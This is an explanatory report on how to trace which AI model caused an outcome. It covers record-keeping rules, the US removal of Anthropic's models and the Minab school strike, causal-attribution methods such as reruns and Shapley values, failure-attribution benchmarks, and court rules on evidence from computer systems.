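| M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04 | In documentation | No | No | The system or contract |
| M-21-31 | Perhaps, through cloud logs | No | Perhaps the supplier called | Security-related events |
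| Federal Records Act | If needed to document the decision | Same | Same | The decision |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes, in a list | No | Router's choice and reason | Each output, for routing |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Yes, in a list | Partly, through notices of change | Routing rationale, according to BSA | Each output, for routing |
| Australia's technical standard | Yes | Version data | No | Audit log entries |
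| UK transparency record | Yes | Version of the tool's model | No | The tool |
| Canada's directive | In documentation | Right to test released versions | No | The decision and the system |

Only the GSA drafts specifically mention routing. None of the rules clearly requires a single record for each decision that combines the exact model snapshot, the router's choice and any fallback.

Few of the rules would have kept such a record until the appeal on 10 November:

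| Rule | Minimum period | Earliest deletion of a record from 10 March | Still there on 10 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Six months, or longer if appropriate | 10 September 2026 | Not necessarily |
| GSA drafts | 90 days after a security incident | No minimum without an incident | Not necessarily |
| M-21-31 | 12 months active, then 18 months cold | September 2028 | Yes, if the log was in scope |
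| Federal Records Act | Set by the schedule for that type of record | Depends on how the office classified it | Yes, if filed with the claim |

GSA's 90-day period would probably never have begun. Its drafts use the definition of an incident from federal cybersecurity law, which is about threats to information and computer systems. A model misreading a payslip while everything else runs normally is unlikely to count as an incident. Even if someone had treated the refusal as an incident on the day it happened, the period would have ended on 8 June.

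Under the AI Act, the claimant would have to rely on the word "appropriate". If people have a year to appeal against a refusal, keeping the log for only six months hardly seems appropriate to the system's purpose. But the office might learn that it had misread the word only after deleting the log. It would be safer for the contract to set a fixed retention period long enough to cover appeals and any related lawsuits.

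## What happened when the US government had to remove one company's models?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months. Agencies first had to find out where they were using those models, and no rule clearly required them to record which model answered each request. Removing one company's products is a fairly easy version of the attribution problem, since nobody needs to know the snapshot or the route. The removal still took longer than six months.

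### The dispute and the court rulings

Anthropic's Claude had handled classified military work since 2024. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, includes both sides' arguments. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that fire without human approval, and that mass surveillance could violate people's rights. The Pentagon argued that the law and the armed forces should determine how it uses its software, and that a private company shouldn't apply its own rules inside the chain of command.

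WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that when the talks failed, Trump announced a six-month phase-out for federal agencies, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The government normally uses that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent Anthropic formal notice on 5 March, effective immediately.

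Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged in her court. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling let the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic by cutting it off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026), the majority found the designation reasonable, took seriously Hegseth's concern that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Anthropic disagreed and said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision.

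The rulings can coexist because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws and each court considered one of them, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent. The administration was also divided. A week after Lin's ruling, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). GSA, meanwhile, has offered civilian agencies a discount on Claude. A contractor that works for several departments may therefore have to remove Claude from one system and keep it in another, and would then need a separate list of models for each system.

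### Finding Claude inside other products

Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Accountants can check this from invoices, and a small company usually knows what it subscribes to. Start-ups with defence contracts began replacing Claude within days, according to Capital Brief, and an investor in some of them said the companies interpreted the government's requirements very strictly.

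In July, more than four months after Trump's order, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for all Anthropic products and services and remove them by 1 September. TechNews reported this in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), citing a memo that Breaking Defense had obtained. The laboratory may have wanted its contractors only to confirm a list it already had, but the instruction to search suggests that it didn't have a complete one.

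Invoices from Anthropic don't show every use of its models, because an agency may be paying another company for access. An agency's system can use Claude through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock, through a gateway that switches between suppliers, or as part of another company's product, as happened with Palantir's Maven.

Suppose the government had banned Supplier B, whose model in the benefits system is only a fallback. The office could look for it in several ways:

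| Where the office looks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Its own contracts and invoices | Nothing, because it pays only the contractor |
| Traffic leaving its own servers | Nothing, if the requests leave from the contractor's servers |
| The contractor's log for a quiet week | Nothing, if Supplier A had no outages and refused no requests |
| The contractor's code and settings | The fallback, if the search covers Supplier B's web address as well as its name |
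| An SBOM for AI, which lists a system's models | The fallback, if the contractor included it |

An office that tried only the first three could report in good faith that it didn't use Supplier B, but Supplier B's model would start writing letters again the next time Supplier A had an outage.

A surer method is to cancel the access keys, the codes that let software call a model, and see what stops working. The benefits office could do that on a Sunday. The Pentagon could hardly try it on software it was using in a war, so before cutting anything off, it would have needed good records of which systems depended on Claude. A clause GSA was drafting at the time would have required contractors to provide lists of their models, but it wasn't in force.

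On 10 September, after the six months had run out, Michael estimated that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models. He expected to finish the move by the end of the month. It isn't clear whether the figure refers to systems, users or requests, and it covers only the uses officials had found. For example, if they knew of 200 uses and had moved 180, they would report 90%, but if another 50 were still hidden inside other products, the true share would be 72%.

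Searching for the models caused only part of the delay. 吳 reports that a former defence official told the BBC these tools aren't "plug and play" and that removing them after integration would be painful. Even when officials know exactly where a model is, testing a replacement can take months.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

Public accounts of when Maven stopped using Claude are hard to reconcile. They include statements by officials and Palantir, and press reports such as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) and an article by The Next Web (2026). Maven should have been one of the easier systems to account for, because everyone involved knew it contained Claude.

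| Date in 2026 | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Tech Times | The Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems |
| 10 June | The Next Web | Maven ran on Claude |
| 10 September | Michael, quoted by Vincent | All the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" |
| By 12 October | The BBC's sources, according to 吳 | The military had used Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran |
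| By 12 October | Pentagon officials, in the same BBC report | The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar of Palantir, quoted by Stan | "It's already been replaced", with no effect on operations |

Sankar's statement is consistent with the BBC's sources, since the military could have used Claude on 3 October and replaced it by the 11th. Michael's account conflicts with those sources. If "months ago" meant at least two months, Maven had finished switching by about 10 July, only a month after The Next Web described it as running on Claude. Such a quick switch is possible if the tests were nearly over.

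Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if they meant different systems. In 吳's summary, the sources described work in the military's main intelligence and data systems, which could include some of the 10% that hadn't yet moved. "Moved" could also mean that Maven's standard model had changed while applications staff had built earlier still called Claude. Application developers choose their own models, so one office could switch months before another, much as the Marine Corps ruled out Claude while other forces still used it.

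It's also possible that somebody was wrong. Michael was defending a decision he supported. Palantir benefits if customers believe they can change models easily, and Sankar said this ability was driving its commercial growth. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge how much they knew or why they talked.

A daily count of the requests that Maven sent to Claude between 10 June and 11 October would probably show whether and when Maven stopped using Claude. These 124 numbers would not reveal any targets or prompts. The best source would be whoever hosted Claude on the classified networks, because every request had to reach the host, while Palantir's logs might miss applications that called the model by another path. The host could also give the date it cancelled Maven's access keys, after which Maven could no longer have used the model.

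Palantir should have the settings of the applications built on its software, which would show whether some of them kept calling Claude after the standard model changed. The Pentagon is best placed to obtain both sets of records, and it decides what the public sees. Anthropic may know how much the government paid, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company lacks the access to see how the military used its models.

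### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order and the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed much of a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 157 (a UN mission) to 175 (Defense One, 2026). Most of the dead were children. According to Just Security, the weapon was a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* noted that five months later the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

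US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Maven, which included Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, which cited earlier reports. These reports make it plausible that a model handled information about the school, but don't show that one did.

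The best-supported explanation so far is that the military relied on old data. The building had once belonged to a military base, and Central Command still labelled it as part of the base. Just Security describes reports that officers set the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information without checking it against current images. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because their systems weren't connected.

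Reports disagree about how the building became a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. They thought the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that Central Command had built up over decades, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role unclear but also described the school as being on an AI-generated target list. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site. These accounts could be consistent if software copied an old entry from Central Command's list onto a new one.

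Even if Maven recommended the school, that wouldn't mean Claude did. Maven grew out of a project that began in the 2010s, years before Claude existed, and contains other software. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly, but works with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest. An ordinary database search could have selected the building from its old label, without a language model. Claude could also have summarised the outdated record accurately, or made a separate mistake. Someone who knew only that the site had appeared in Maven couldn't tell which of these had happened.

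Amodei has said he doesn't know what role Claude played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing" and said it hadn't broken Anthropic's rules, because a person made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person decided. Even if they're right, that doesn't establish which program suggested the target or what the person saw before approving it.

The value of that approval depends partly on how long the reviewers had. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike, though planning isn't the same as reviewing and others may check the targets too. Semafor's sources said that human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the last day or two before the strike.

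Official investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, according to The New York Times. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that their conclusions were still unpublished on 23 October and that AI's role was unresolved. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel budget until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA.

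Outsiders can't use the statistical tests described earlier, because they don't have the output. An investigator would need Maven's records of when this target entered the list, which program put it there and which data that program used. The investigator would also need the reviewers' names, what each reviewer saw and, if a model took part, its snapshot, the text it received and its reply. The Pentagon would control most of this information, and Palantir might hold some of the logs.

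Removing Claude may have put some of that evidence at risk, because a contractor rushing to delete every Anthropic product could easily delete its logs and settings too. Nobody has reported that this happened in Maven. Future removal orders should require contractors to save those records before deleting the software, and to ask the supplier to keep the snapshot.

### Missing records or secret ones

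The Pentagon may still know which models it used. It may have a full log of Maven's requests and a complete file on the Minab target, and be keeping both secret. The public evidence shows more clearly that outsiders lacked information. Reporters had conflicting statements about Maven and no records to check them against, and the Senate committee was still trying to get the Minab investigation released.

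Secrecy should be less of an obstacle at a benefits office, where a claimant can usually ask to see her own file. The office might still find it harder to remove a model, because it has far less power over suppliers than the Pentagon does.

The phase-out also tested only whether agencies could find one company's models. To trace the results of a single faulty model snapshot, agencies would have needed records of which systems had called it and when.

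## Which model caused the outcome when several contributed?

Suppose the benefits office had kept a perfect log of the claim it refused on 10 March. The log would show that the reader model put two conflicting lines on the fact sheet, "Monthly pay: 3,280" and "February pay: 1,640". The router sent the sheet to the small drafting model, which used the wrong line and refused the claim. The checker compared the letter with the sheet and flagged nothing, and the caseworker signed the letter unchanged.

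Nobody could now dispute which models ran or what each one read and wrote, but people could still disagree about which of them caused the refusal. That depends on what would have happened under different conditions, which no log records. For example, the large drafting model might have noticed the conflict, and the small one might have picked the wrong figure even from a correct sheet.

### When the but-for test fails

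The usual test, in law and in ordinary life, is whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause. If a correct fact sheet would have led to an approval, the reader's mistake caused the refusal. Several parts can pass this test, since a better checker might also have stopped the refusal letter.

The test fails when two faults would each have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose the sheet had listed only the wrong monthly figure, and a bug also made the drafting model use the largest amount on any sheet. The drafting model would still have picked the yearly total of 3,280 if the sheet had been correct, and it would still have copied the wrong monthly figure if there had been no bug. Correcting either fault alone would not have prevented the refusal, so neither passes the test, even though the two together plainly caused it.

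The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that covers such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
2. If the suspected cause had been different, and certain other facts had stayed fixed, the outcome would not have happened.
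3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

The definition has changed mainly in which "other facts" an investigator may fix. The 2001 and 2005 versions allow values that those facts never had, within limits. An investigator can imagine that the drafting model had no bug, in which case the reader's mistake decides the outcome and so counts as a cause. The same argument makes the bug a cause. The 2015 version allows only the actual values. Because the bug existed, correcting the sheet alone makes no difference, so only the two faults together count as a cause. That answer is probably more useful to a developer, who needs to know that fixing only one fault won't help.

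Backups cause a different problem, because the outcome might have happened even without the model that produced it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, but Suzy still broke it. Halpern gets this result by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so that without Suzy's throw it would not have broken. Similarly, if the small drafting model had been down on 10 March, Supplier B's fallback might have written the same refusal. The small model's letter still caused the actual refusal, because Supplier B's model wrote nothing for this claim. An investigator can find the facts to hold fixed in a log of every attempt.

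Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition of actual causation is right. Which model counts as a cause can also change with the facts an investigator includes. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. An expert who relies on one of these definitions should name the version and list the facts included.

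### Rerunning the claim with one part replaced

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a fault usually makes a refusal more likely rather than certain. An investigator can measure the increase with a *counterfactual rerun*, which means replacing one part, keeping the rest the same, repeating the process many times and comparing the refusal rates.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software for doing this with AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps, often using tools. The software can have a model answer again, force a particular answer, replace a tool's result, edit the text the model reads or swap in another model from a chosen step onwards.

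For the refused claim, the office could take the faulty fact sheet from the log, write a corrected one, and give both to each drafting model. Suppose it finds these refusal rates, counting only letters that pass the checker:

| | Large drafting model | Small drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reader (corrected sheet) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Faulty reader (original sheet) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Replacing only the reader lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If the office ran each version 200 times, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would be about 0.52 to 0.68. With 20 runs of each, it would be about 0.36 to 0.84, which would show that the reader mattered but leave the size of its effect uncertain.

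The rates also give a rough answer about the claimant's own letter. With the small drafting model, 100 runs on the faulty sheet produce 90 refusals, and 100 on the corrected sheet produce 30. If the fault never prevents a refusal, it was necessary for 60 of the 90 refusals (67%), and the other 30 would have happened anyway. By the same calculation, using the small drafting model instead of the large one was necessary for 40 of the 90 (44%). The rates can't show whether either was necessary for this particular letter.

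Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it, which can make a harmless step look important. Suppose only the drafting model's answer varies, and it refuses the claim in 60% of runs. Rerunning from the router also produces refusals 60% of the time, even if the router makes the same choice every time. Rerunning from the checker produces a refusal every time, because the refusal letter has already been written. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where a rerun can still change the outcome, which in this example is the drafting step.

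Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim with reruns, or with a method that reruns have validated. Someone who only reads the log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time.

They also show why an investigator should first rerun the system unchanged. They saved 24 states from a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run for nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 states at 20%. The saved files had left out the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. After the researchers added it, the copies matched the original run for all 24 states.

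The task's final result was the same in every run, so this error might not affect an office that only counts refusals. But the experiment didn't involve a language model. The office also has a more basic problem with the drafting models, since a supplier's service may not reproduce an old output even with the right snapshot.

### Dividing the effect between two faults

Replacing one part at a time counts some of the harm twice. Replacing only the reader lowers the refusal rate by 0.6, and replacing only the drafting model lowers it by 0.4. These add up to 1.0, but replacing both lowers the rate by only 0.8. Each fault makes the other worse, and both figures include that extra harm.

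The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this. The investigator starts with no faults, introduces them one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Added by the reader | Added by the drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reader first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Drafting model first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

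The shares add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.1 is the chance of a refusal with neither fault. A share of 0.5 means that the reader's fault raised the chance of refusal by 50 percentage points on average, not that the reader deserves half the blame.

Shah tested this method on a simulated failure that occurs only when two steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero, which is close to correct. So far, the software has been tested only in simulations like this one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses Shapley values to divide responsibility, and proves that the method satisfies certain fairness and consistency conditions.

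Each extra part doubles the number of versions to run. If the office also varied the checker, the router's threshold and the standing instructions, it would need 32 versions, or 6,400 runs at 200 runs per version. The letters would cost at most about $140, at 2.2 cents each. For systems with many more parts, an investigator can estimate each part's share from a random sample of the orders.

The shares also depend on the *baseline*, which is what the investigator substitutes for the suspected part. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), deciding which parts to keep or remove doesn't fully define what the investigator is attributing. In the benefits system, removing the reader would leave the drafting model with nothing to read, so the office has to choose a substitute.

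The drafting model's share of 0.3 comes from comparing the small model with the large one. Suppose the office instead compares the small model with a repaired version, which refuses the claim 80% of the time with the faulty sheet and 20% with the corrected one. The original small model adds only 0.1 to the probability of refusal in either order (0.3 − 0.2 or 0.9 − 0.8), and the reader adds 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2 or 0.9 − 0.3).

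Both calculations are correct, but they measure different effects. Comparing the large and small models measures the effect of the router sending the claim to the small one. Comparing the small model with a repaired copy measures the effect of its defect. In this example, most of the drafting model's apparent share comes from the router, or from whoever set its cost threshold. The router can be a cause even if it followed its rules perfectly. Supplier A would presumably prefer the repaired model as the baseline and the contractor the large one, so they should agree on a baseline before anyone runs the test.

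### Having a model find the faulty step

Reruns are practical for one disputed letter but harder for thousands of failures in systems that take dozens of steps. Researchers have therefore tried giving the log to a language model and asking it which agent failed and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The tasks are questions for a general assistant and may require browsing the web or reading files.

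Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the *decisive error* in each log, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this by reading the logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three methods with GPT-4o. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps.

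Accuracy had risen a lot by late 2026. Better instructions seem to explain much of the improvement in tests by Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*. Given the complete log and simple instructions, GLM-5.3-Flash found the right step 9.8% of the time. More detailed instructions raised this to 39.1%. It rose to 46.7% when they also cut repeated text and rearranged the log to show how agents had passed information to each other. With the same method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step about as often and the right agent more often.

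Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, got similar results without giving the model the correct answer to the failed task. Their method traces how each error spreads through later steps before it selects a suspected step. They then prompt a model to judge whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure, but they don't rerun anything to check.

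More complete logs also improved attribution. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with full records of what each agent had read. A model diagnosing these failures identified the faulty step 17% of the time when it saw only the agents' outputs, and 30% when it also saw their inputs and details of the system. Letting it rerun suspected steps raised this to 33%.

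| Study | Failures tested | Correct answer given? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | Who&When | Average of with and without | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-built systems | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
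| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Their own 220 failures | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers, because a program that disagrees with the official label may still agree with a competent expert. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

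High scores can be misleading as well. Who&When Pro is a larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers inserted an error into successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they knew what had caused each failure. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors can be easy to recognise. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple classifier found 95% to 100% of them, even though it read the reasoning at each step separately and so couldn't compare steps. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of those that agents had made on their own. An office considering such a tool should test it on real mistakes from its own systems.

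The benefits system runs a handful of parts in a fixed order, so a fault should be easier to find there than in a benchmark log of 156 steps. But benchmark researchers already know which runs failed, while the office may not learn that a letter is wrong until someone appeals. *POIROT* (2026) criticises benchmarks such as Who&When for using short tasks and a few generic agents, and for leaving out cases with several faults. Its own benchmark covers clinical rehabilitation and algorithmic trading, and counts an answer as correct only if it identifies exactly the right set of faulty agents. This scoring rule suits the refused claim better, because the reader and the drafting model may both have been at fault.

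*Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes public benefits systems whose tasks range from data entry to deciding who is eligible. Who&When has no comparable tasks and no official who signs the result. For now, these tools are probably more useful for finding patterns than for settling individual cases. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often, although they were often wrong about single logs. An auditor with 1,000 refusal letters could use these methods to decide which part of the system to test first.

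### The checker and the caseworker

Under Who&When's rule, the reader would be to blame if correcting its mistake would have led to an approval, because that mistake came first. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later part if its job was to catch the error and it failed to, since the system could still have recovered until then. Using their rule on the same log can therefore shift the blame from the reader to the checker or the caseworker.

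The fact sheet listed 3,280 as monthly pay, so the checker could reasonably find that the letter matched it. A checker that also read the payslip would probably have caught the mistake. The contractor's decision to give the checker only the fact sheet is therefore a plausible cause, even if the checker worked as intended.

If every missed chance to stop the letter counted as a cause, the list of causes would be very long. The office's director, for example, could also have read the payslip. Halpern discusses limiting such lists by ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. Directors don't normally read payslips, so the director's failure to do so doesn't count as a cause. Whether the caseworker's failure counts depends on what caseworkers in that office normally do.

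There is little evidence on how often officials overturn AI suggestions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues note in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that governments use risk scores widely but that little is known about how staff respond to them. In one encouraging result, staff at a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But those workers probably had other information about the family, while a caseworker who sees only a finished letter has nothing to compare it with.

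An office can count how often its caseworkers change a draft, but that figure is hard to interpret. If they change 2% of letters, the drafts may nearly always be right, or the caseworkers may rarely check them. The office would learn more by putting 50 letters with known mistakes into the ordinary queue, counting how many the caseworkers stop, and withdrawing the rest before anyone posts them.

Suppose they stop 15 of the 50, or 30%, and that the caseworker who handled the refused claim signed without reading. An average colleague would have lowered the chance of sending the refusal from 0.9 to 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), and one who checked every payslip would have lowered it to almost zero. But if managers expected each caseworker to sign 200 letters in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes, few people could have checked them all, so the workload may also be a cause.

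## What evidence about an AI system will a court accept?

Administrative appeal bodies usually accept any relevant document, so the claimant's payslip should be enough to win her appeal. Courts are stricter. In a US federal court, a party must show that any log entry it offers is genuine, and that the method behind any conclusion requiring expertise, such as the refusal rates from a set of reruns, is reliable. The contractor may claim that the records are trade secrets, and either side may first have to contest that claim to get them.

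### Authenticating a log

The bar for showing that a record is genuine is low. Under Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For computer records, a witness can meet this bar under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person do this in a written certificate, as long as the other side gets notice. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of data, which a technician can check by comparing hashes.

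*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a company trying to prove that a hacker's computer connected to its website. An expert can certify how the web server's log works and that the printout is accurate. If the other side doesn't dispute this in time, nobody has to testify about it.

Such a certificate covers only part of what a party may want to prove. The same article describes *United States v. Browne*, in which an appeals court accepted Facebook's business records as evidence that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. The court didn't accept them as business records of what the messages said, because Facebook neither checks nor relies on the content. Similarly, Supplier B could certify that its January snapshot answered request b-377 on 10 March, but not that the income stated in the letter was correct.

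Courts can reject vague certificates. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. In one, a Mississippi court rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they didn't address the system's accuracy. In another, a New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate didn't establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. Parties rarely depend on this rule alone. Thirteen of the opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, and the party offering the evidence used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two.

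The witness has to describe the version of the system that made the record, and that version may no longer exist. An engineer who joined the contractor in October can't say from experience how its logging software worked on 10 March. She could probably work it out from the old source code and the deployment records, but if the contractor has overwritten both, she can describe only the current version.

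Accuracy also depends on what the party wants to prove. The "drafter-large" entry is good evidence of which model the software requested, but not of which one produced the response. A certificate stating only that "the log is accurate" would obscure this difference, and the claimant's lawyer might not know to ask about it.

### The Post Office cases

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that it was. Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal that requirement, as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu.

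Over the next 15 years or so, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on shortfalls in Horizon's accounts. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as private prosecutions. The presumption meant that defendants had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that might have contained it. For example, Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. When sub-postmasters sued in *Bates v Post Office*, the Post Office at first resisted handing over the log and called it a "red herring".

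The judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence, and closed the call in April without committing to a replacement. The hard part is deciding which evidence a new rule should cover. The ministry didn't want prosecutors to have to prove that a phone works every time they rely on a text message, so it suggested leaving out routine material such as messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

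The presumption suits language models particularly badly, because a model can be wrong when nothing has broken. In the earlier example, the drafting model had a 3% chance of writing 3,280 instead of 1,640. Even if every chip and program worked as designed, about three letters in a hundred would refuse somebody who qualified. Evidence that the computer worked properly on 10 March would therefore do very little to show whether the letter was right.

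### Rule 702 and the draft Rule 707

Under Rule 702, a party offering expert evidence in a US federal court must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court and that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who had rerun the claim 20 times with each fact sheet would expect to be challenged on whether 20 runs were enough.

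Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover AI output that serves as expert opinion when no expert testifies, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Suppose the office wants to prove that its letter was correct, and a caseworker testifies that the checker found no errors. The checker's finding is a kind of expert opinion, but the caseworker doesn't know how the checker reached it. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could show that the checker's output was genuine, but not that it was reliable.

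The committee that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence has proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later, it rewrote the draft and decided not to advance it yet. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence", which most commenters found too broad. It would also require advance notice and ordinarily an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

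The revised text would need another round of comment, and the committee first planned to consult technology experts in the autumn of 2026. The study of Rule 901(b)(9) gives December 2029 as the earliest date the revised text could take effect. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

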